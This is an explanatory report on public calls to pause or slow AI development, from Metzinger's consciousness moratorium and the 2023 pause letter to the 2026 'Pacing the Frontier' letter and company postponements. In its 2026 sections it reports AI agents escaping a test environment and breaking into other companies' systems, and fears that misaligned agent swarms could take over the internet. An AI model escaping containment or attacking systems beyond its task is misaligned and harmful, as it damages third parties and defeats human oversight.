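- it has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences some states as its own;
- some of those states feel bad, for example because something keeps frustrating its preferences;
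- it cannot recognise these states as mere representations, and so cannot distance itself from them.

If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by reliably ruling out any one of its conditions. For instance, they might build a conscious system with no sense of self. Governments could then relax the ban before 2050, or extend it if the problem proved harder than expected.

Metzinger's ban on "knowingly" risking consciousness would be hard to apply. Berg's committee in 1974 named experiments that any biologist could recognise, but a company training a large language model cannot say whether it is risking consciousness, because experts disagree about what consciousness requires. A strict reading of the ban would make the company stop, while a lenient one would let it continue by declaring the risk negligible. A ban might also hold back research needed to find out whether existing systems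 suffer, which is perhaps why Metzinger would still allow research into the conditions for consciousness.

The best-known proposal since then is much milder. In February 2025 more than 100 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and the actor Stephen Fry, signed an open letter supporting five principles for responsible research on AI consciousness. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, and Theodoros Lappas, a computer scientist in Athens, had proposed the principles in a paper. Under the principles, organisations should give priority to research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious machines, and try to build such machines only if doing so serves that aim and they have effective ways to limit suffering. They should also proceed in stages and consult outside experts, share what they learn unless it would help irresponsible people, and avoid overconfident claims. Butlin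 and Lappas also addressed the principles to other AI developers, because they might create a conscious system by accident.

The Guardian's headline was "AI systems could be 'caused to suffer' if consciousness achieved, says research". The "if" makes it more careful than most headlines about AI, but "says research" suggests a discovery, when Butlin and Lappas had made an ethical argument about a possibility. Readers had to read the article to learn that the signatories wanted conditions on the work, not a halt. The article also mentioned that the advertising group WPP partly funded Conscium, the organisation behind the letter, and that WPP's chief AI officer was a co-founder of Conscium. Conscium studies machine consciousness, so it was proposing rules under which its own research could continue. That is a reason to read the rules closely, though Berg and his colleagues also helped to write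 the rules for their own experiments.

Critics object to the project for several reasons. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. If so, no ordinary computer will ever be conscious, and preparing for suffering machines may waste sympathy that people and animals need. He still thinks nobody should try to build a conscious machine. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, went further and called work on the welfare of AI systems "premature, and frankly dangerous", because it might encourage people to believe that chatbots have feelings and to demand rights for them. He wants companies to avoid building machines that seem conscious, which is also a restriction, but one that engineers could follow without first solving the problem of consciousness.

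Anthropic has expanded its work instead of restricting it. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on the welfare of its models, and in August it gave some versions of Claude the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. The company said it remained deeply uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. It has continued to train more capable models. Metzinger's moratorium would forbid this if the company knew that it risked making a model conscious.

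## What did the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and the statements that followed it, achieve?

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Journalists around the world were writing about it within a day, whereas few people outside philosophy had noticed Metzinger's call for a pause of almost thirty years in work on artificial consciousness. No company agreed to FLI's pause, but politicians began to discuss dangers that they had mostly left to specialists. People still disagree about how much the letter contributed to that change, and whether it drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

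### What was supposed to stop

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the computation in which a model learns from data, so the pause would have mainly delayed the next generation of models, while companies could have continued to sell GPT-4, build products with it and study smaller systems. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

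The pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted governments to set up regulators for AI, keep track of large concentrations of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. OpenAI had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent reviews before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used. The signatories agreed and said that point had come.

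On the day the letter came out, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the signatories had neither defined "powerful" nor explained how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the organisers' *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run and stopping runs above some threshold. That could have worked in principle, because only a few companies owned enough chips to exceed a high threshold. But the organisers named no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 had taken, so outsiders did not know what the threshold was.

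FLI cited the biologists' halt of the 1970s as a precedent, but those biologists had paused their own work. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed in 2023, but nobody from OpenAI did. Most signatories were asking a handful of companies to pause work that the signatories could not have done themselves. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–2009, called the proposal a terrible idea and said nobody could realistically carry it out without government enforcement, which he also opposed.

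### Real and false signatures

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw it when someone asked them to sign. On the first day the list had more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. It now has 31,810.

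Some early signatures were fake. After someone shared the letter on social media before its official release, pranksters added the names of Sam Altman, Bill Gates, China's president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Altman's name was especially surprising because he appeared to be telling his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell, in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the institute had removed the Altman and Gates signatures and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. FLI stopped displaying new signatures until it could catch up, and said it had verified the most prominent ones directly.

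The false names made it easier to dismiss the letter in its first week, but they were a small part of the list. Several real signatories agreed with only part of the text, which probably mattered more. Mostaque wrote almost immediately that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

### What the companies did

In May Google (2023) released a new language model, PaLM 2, and announced that its next one, Gemini, was "still in training". PaLM 2 was generally weaker than GPT-4, so the request did not cover it. Google unveiled Gemini in December and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, so its training was almost certainly the kind that the signatories had wanted to stop. Anthropic and Meta also released new models in the summer. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier in the month that he signed the letter, and he announced it in July.

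OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, and in June he said it still had a lot of work to do first. If he was right, the company that had provoked the letter did not train a successor to GPT-4 during the six months the signatories had asked for. But he never suggested that OpenAI was complying. He complained that the signatories had overlooked safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, by which he probably meant plugins that let the model use the web and other software.

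OpenAI could thus nearly meet the request without changing its plans. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in *Pause For Thought*, his account of an online debate about pausing AI held that September. Most people, he wrote, expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The debate's organisers could not find any participant to argue for a six-month pause, although many of them had signed the letter. Alexander concluded that the six-month pause was such a diluted compromise that nobody really supported it, and that people had signed to support one or another of the positions it combined.

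### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, had reached a similar conclusion that spring by asking the signatories. The two MIT computer science students, who did the study for a course, emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in total. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest by filling in a form. The interviewees came from five continents and included company executives, law professors and retired academics who had seen AI develop since the perceptron, an early neural network. All the interviewees approved the students' descriptions of their views.

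Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed because they wanted somebody to pay attention, though they did not all have the same audience in mind:

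- Some were thinking of the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.
- Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
- Many wanted the public to take an interest, and were content for the proposal itself to fail if it got people talking.

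Their worries were just as varied, and included convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, badly paid workers who label data in poor countries, and the power of a few companies. Several thought that releasing systems nobody understood was bad engineering. Winfield asked people to imagine a railway company with the motto "move fast and break things". Some feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. But Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that "doomsday is not upon us", and they report that a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter.

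This finding needs some caution because about three-quarters of the people the students emailed did not contribute, and signatories who disliked the talk of doom had an extra reason to explain themselves. The students' forms had no question about extinction, so the "large majority" is their impression from the answers rather than a count. Still, FLI had approached these people personally before publication, and it would be odd if later signatories, who had only clicked on a web page, were much more united.

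The headlines conveyed little of this. Kahn's headline in Fortune named Musk and Wozniak, although his article went through the letter carefully and quoted several critics. Reuters' headline, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, tied the whole effort to Musk. His foundation was a major donor to FLI, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. In March, WIRED reported that leading technologists wanted a pause on ChatGPT, which they had not asked for. In August, it covered Struckman and Kupiec's work under a headline describing many of the signatories as not "AI doomers". The correction was fair, but it came almost five months later, after most people had formed an idea of who had signed and why.

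### From a pause to a sentence to a prohibition

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a 22-word statement. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not ask anyone to stop work on AI. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to "open up discussion".

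The statement contained no request, and it attracted people who had not signed the letter. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) remarked that Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause, and that the one-sentence statement hardly offered more. The company heads could endorse the statement without changing their plans, much as researchers could when they signed the 2015 letter on research priorities.

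Journalists had good reason to write about extinction this time, since the word was in the statement. If anything, the organisers made the claim stronger by headlining the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) with a warning from scientists of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had only listed AI alongside nuclear war as a global priority, which is not quite the same as calling the two risks equally large. The Associated Press reporter O'Brien opened more soberly, with a new warning from scientists and technology leaders, and then quoted the statement in full.

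FLI went much further in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

| Text | What the signatories wanted | When it would end | Heads of leading AI companies |
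|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A global priority, with no particular action | No end stated | All three signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Altman and Amodei did not sign, nor did Musk |

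The 2025 statement fixes one fault of the pause letter. Alexander had objected that when the six months ended, everyone would be more or less back where they started. The 2025 prohibition depends on conditions, so it does not lapse after a set time. The second condition also gives the public the kind of say that Science for the People demanded in 1975. But the statement is vaguer than the pause letter, which covered anything better than GPT-4. It contains no test for superintelligence, so a company can say that its next model is not superintelligence without being proved wrong. The signatories also did not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree.

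### Harry, Meghan and two Steves

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2025 statement, but most readers first heard about other signatories. These included Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex; the musician will.i.am; the businessman Richard Branson; and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Guardian's headline mentioned Harry and Meghan before the AI pioneers. The title of Futurism's article, *Steves Unite*, refers to the first name Bannon shares with Wozniak.

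Reporters had better reason to dwell on the famous names than in 2015, when they used Musk's and Hawking's fears to explain a much calmer letter. The signatories were now asking for public support as a condition, so it was news that a duke, a pop star and a nationalist broadcaster all agreed. But the attention to names left less room for questions about the proposal itself, such as who would enforce it and on whom.

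Futurism noted who had not signed, which deserved more attention. Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft were missing, as was Musk, who had backed the pause in 2023. All four ran businesses that a prohibition might have affected.

Journalists mostly wrote that the signatories wanted a "ban". Russell objected that the statement only demanded adequate safety measures before anyone went ahead, and was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. The journalists' description seems closer to the text, which begins by calling for a prohibition.

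### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The most persistent objection to all three texts has come from researchers who study the harm AI does now. The first sentence of FLI's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. Three days after the letter's release, the four replied through the DAIR Institute, a research organisation founded by Gebru. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote (DAIR, 2023). They said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, and listed the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

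They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because they thought such language misleads people into trusting what chatbots produce and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products do.

Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face put the objection more bluntly, calling the letter "essentially misdirection". Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Arvind Narayanan of Princeton agreed that some of the long-term concerns were valid, but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They thought such talk helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation.

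DAIR overstated its case in one respect. FLI had asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, and had called for watermarks to identify synthetic media, which the DAIR statement also endorses. But FLI's letter contains nothing about data labellers or artists whose work companies had used without permission, and the questions people remembered were about losing control of civilisation.

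FLI answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to its work on the EU's AI Act and on autonomous weapons. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, offered a fuller defence in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have roughly three serious accidents a year, or about one in ten million flights. Price treats this rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everybody. Critics would therefore have to be almost certain that the danger is not real before setting it aside, and Price thought the editors of *Nature* could not possibly be that certain.

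This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't settle whether talking about it crowds out other things. Price himself grants that time and money are finite and somebody has to choose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses this question more directly by dividing the objection into steps. Even if warnings of catastrophe accompanied a boom in investment, they need not have caused it, since ChatGPT may have produced both, and a boom need not make anyone neglect present harms. But the paper concedes that talk of catastrophe could distract people if it concerns only imaginary future systems and explicitly plays down current problems.

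### The experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They published their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the data.

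They assigned the participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the headlines consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

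In the first and third experiments, the frightening headlines slightly raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Comparing the same readers' ratings of present harms with the control group's tests the objection that such headlines distract people from those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
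|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven numbers are positive, though they should be negative if the objection is right in its simplest form. Only the +0.18 clearly remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. The one negative number, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the third, larger experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

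The paper's title is firmer than these mixed results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The design also limits the conclusions, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away, while the real debate has gone on for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament has limited time, and any it spends on superintelligence is unavailable for data labellers.

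DAIR and the other critics were mainly worried about scarcity of this second kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that the warnings simply distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The British government gave the critics some support when it described its first AI summit, in November 2023, as "aimed specifically at frontier AI", the most capable models. But the EU's AI Act, which legislators finished in the months after the summit, deals at length with hiring software, policing and other present uses. Nobody seems to have measured whether the warnings led governments to neglect present harms, so this version of the objection remains unsettled.

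### What the texts changed

A few well-documented cases link these texts to political attention. In the week of the pause letter, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used it to press governments to apply the agency's existing principles on AI ethics. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two steering the AI Act through parliament, replied with their own letter. They disagreed with some of FLI's more alarmist passages but shared its main concern, and they called for a world summit on very powerful AI. At the Senate hearing in May, senators asked their witnesses about the pause. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament.

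In these cases politicians or officials responded to the texts by name. People credit the letter with other effects too, but for most of these the evidence is that they came after it. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists the Senate hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the AI Act. All of these also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which hundreds of millions of people could try or read about, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) claimed more modestly that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. This fits what the signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec they wanted, though other events that spring, such as Hinton's departure from Google, must have helped too.

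The letter may also have hurt its own cause. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that its organisers had engaged in "virtue signaling" and lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. He was one of those developers, so he may have been describing his own irritation. Three of the most important company heads signed the extinction statement two months later, which suggests that the letter had not made them unwilling to address the subject publicly, although they were agreeing to much less than the letter had asked.

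There is no comparable evidence that AI development paused. Gizmodo (2023) reported in October that it had only accelerated. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the companies had slowed somewhat, but he admitted that it was impossible to know. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the call, complained after six months that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to being open about its training data.

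By then the organisers were judging the letter by a different standard. In March they had written, in their answers to questions, that their "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate. In September Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down. He may have hoped for a pause without expecting one, as the interviews show many signatories did from the start. The letter failed to get the companies to pause, but it did rather well at making people feel safe raising the question. Aguirre now placed his hopes for slowing AI down in the British summit.

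The superintelligence statement has had a similar result so far. It has collected more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter, but no government has enacted the prohibition it calls for.

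## What happened when AI company staff and chief executives asked for a slower pace in 2026?

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not sign the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Eleven months later, all three publicly agreed that AI companies should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic have since postponed some of their work, mostly by weeks, but they and Google have also released more capable models. No American law requires any of them to slow down.

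Staff at these companies had earlier made a smaller request, which employers could have granted without delaying any models. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about serious risks. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They wanted employers to stop using such agreements against critics, set up an anonymous way to report problems, and promise not to retaliate.

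### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research behind new AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August, according to a University of Cambridge paper described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

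A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz gives its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories saw a real risk that AI would begin to improve faster than people could understand or control it. People might then need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and there was no way to make everyone slow down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools ..." automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

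The letter does not describe these tools. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, suggested starting with more openness about how companies train models and use them internally, since the public can hardly choose a pace without knowing the current one. He also wanted governments to develop a way for countries to verify each other's promises, even if they never had to use it.

Andrew Trask counted the signatures on the evening of the launch and compared them with each company's staff.

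| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

The shares are rough, because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. They also understate support among senior leaders. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Musk's xAI was the one conspicuous absence. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

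OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as companies, which no AI company had done for the 2023 pause letter. OpenAI said only that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. It also signed a letter in which a group of companies led by Microsoft urged American policymakers not to turn against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That letter, which Anthropic did not sign, came out four days before "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counts 235 signatory companies and thinks they wanted to prevent restrictions imposed in the name of safety.

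People signed "Pacing the Frontier" for different reasons, as they had with the pause letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted governments to be able to agree on a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, at short notice. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

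Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the letter clause by clause and judged the signatories to be "softpedaling". In their first sentence, they wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". According to Soares, some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, it would be closed at once, and nobody would start by praising the commute.

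Soares also disliked the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models breaking into companies, while many signatories were thinking of the end of humanity. The promise of "security measures" bothered him too, because it makes the problem sound ordinary, and he expects no human security to contain a machine that keeps improving itself. He approved of the sentence about losing control and the admission that society might need more time.

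Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was the right choice because it let people sign without first agreeing on how bad the danger was. Soares is right that nobody could tell from the letter how frightened some of the signatories were. But a blunter letter would probably have lost both companies' endorsements, and the case for being able to slow AI development is strong whether people put the risk at 2% or 90%.

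Several journalists wrongly reported that the signatories wanted to slow down now. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) began by saying that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. It mentioned the tools they had asked for in the next paragraph. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* made the same mistake in its headline, but the article itself was more accurate.

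SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) got this right at the same length on the day of the launch. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also kept the condition, writing that the signatories wanted tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's version was true of Gao but not of Ball. About six weeks after it appeared, in September, one of the signatories did ask for a slowdown.

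### Coxon resigns and Amodei writes an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a model. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". In his experience, executives and senior researchers tended to sound calmer in the press than in private.

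Coxon offered an explanation of why people with such fears keep building AI. According to a translation of his posts in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that a private company had no right to take. He was more hopeful about agreements among American companies, which he thought the July break-in had made easier to reach. Preventing a global race, he thought, might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

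Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί*, a Greek summary of Coxon's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, says that he joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

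Four days later Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on his own website. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In August Anthropic had said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet.

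Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that even one or two more years of such work could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is stronger as a case for slowing down in 2026 than as a case against a pause in 2023, because governments could have used six months to prepare even if researchers could not.

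He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
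3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. As a third step, he suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles and considered only just possible.

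*El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), an analysis by the Argentine outlet Infobae, made the most pointed early criticism. It argued that Amodei had repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point, but that the only step he promised to take alone was to let other people watch, and any real slowdown depended on rivals and governments. That was a fair reading in September, when Anthropic had not yet announced any delay of its own.

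The *New York Times* reported that Amodei had "called for a global slowdown", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). This was much closer to the text than CNN's July headline had been, though Amodei was least sure about the global step. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* got the background wrong. It described the July break-in as the work of an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", wrongly presenting the victim as a partner.

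### Rivals agree, and governments respond

Altman replied within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk, who had suggested in July that competitors review one another's models, wrote, "Dario is right." *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward". Hassabis connected it to his July proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models before release. None of the three said in these replies how much slower his company would go, or when.

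President Trump's administration had mostly favoured light regulation until early August, when it set up a voluntary security review for advanced models. The review's terms were unclear, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and on 29 September AI executives went to Washington to meet Trump.

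By mid-October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluations of their work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories. The Accord brought in Google, Meta and xAI, whose leaders, unlike Amodei and Altman, had not promised embedded evaluators. But because it is voluntary, its effect depends on how each company interprets its requirements.

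Some researchers wanted governments to impose safety measures. In a September paper on the risks of an intelligence explosion, 22 experts, including Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, called on policymakers to put auditors inside frontier companies and set "concrete safety requirements". Horvitz had convened the 2009 panel that doubted such an explosion would happen. In October about 400 scientists, not including Yann LeCun, signed a letter calling voluntary commitments insufficient.

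Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than any of the companies by proposing a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. It has not become law.

### What the companies postponed

OpenAI had started postponing work before Amodei's essay. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the company paused some training after the July break-in, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It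 cited the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be skilled enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under its own rules.

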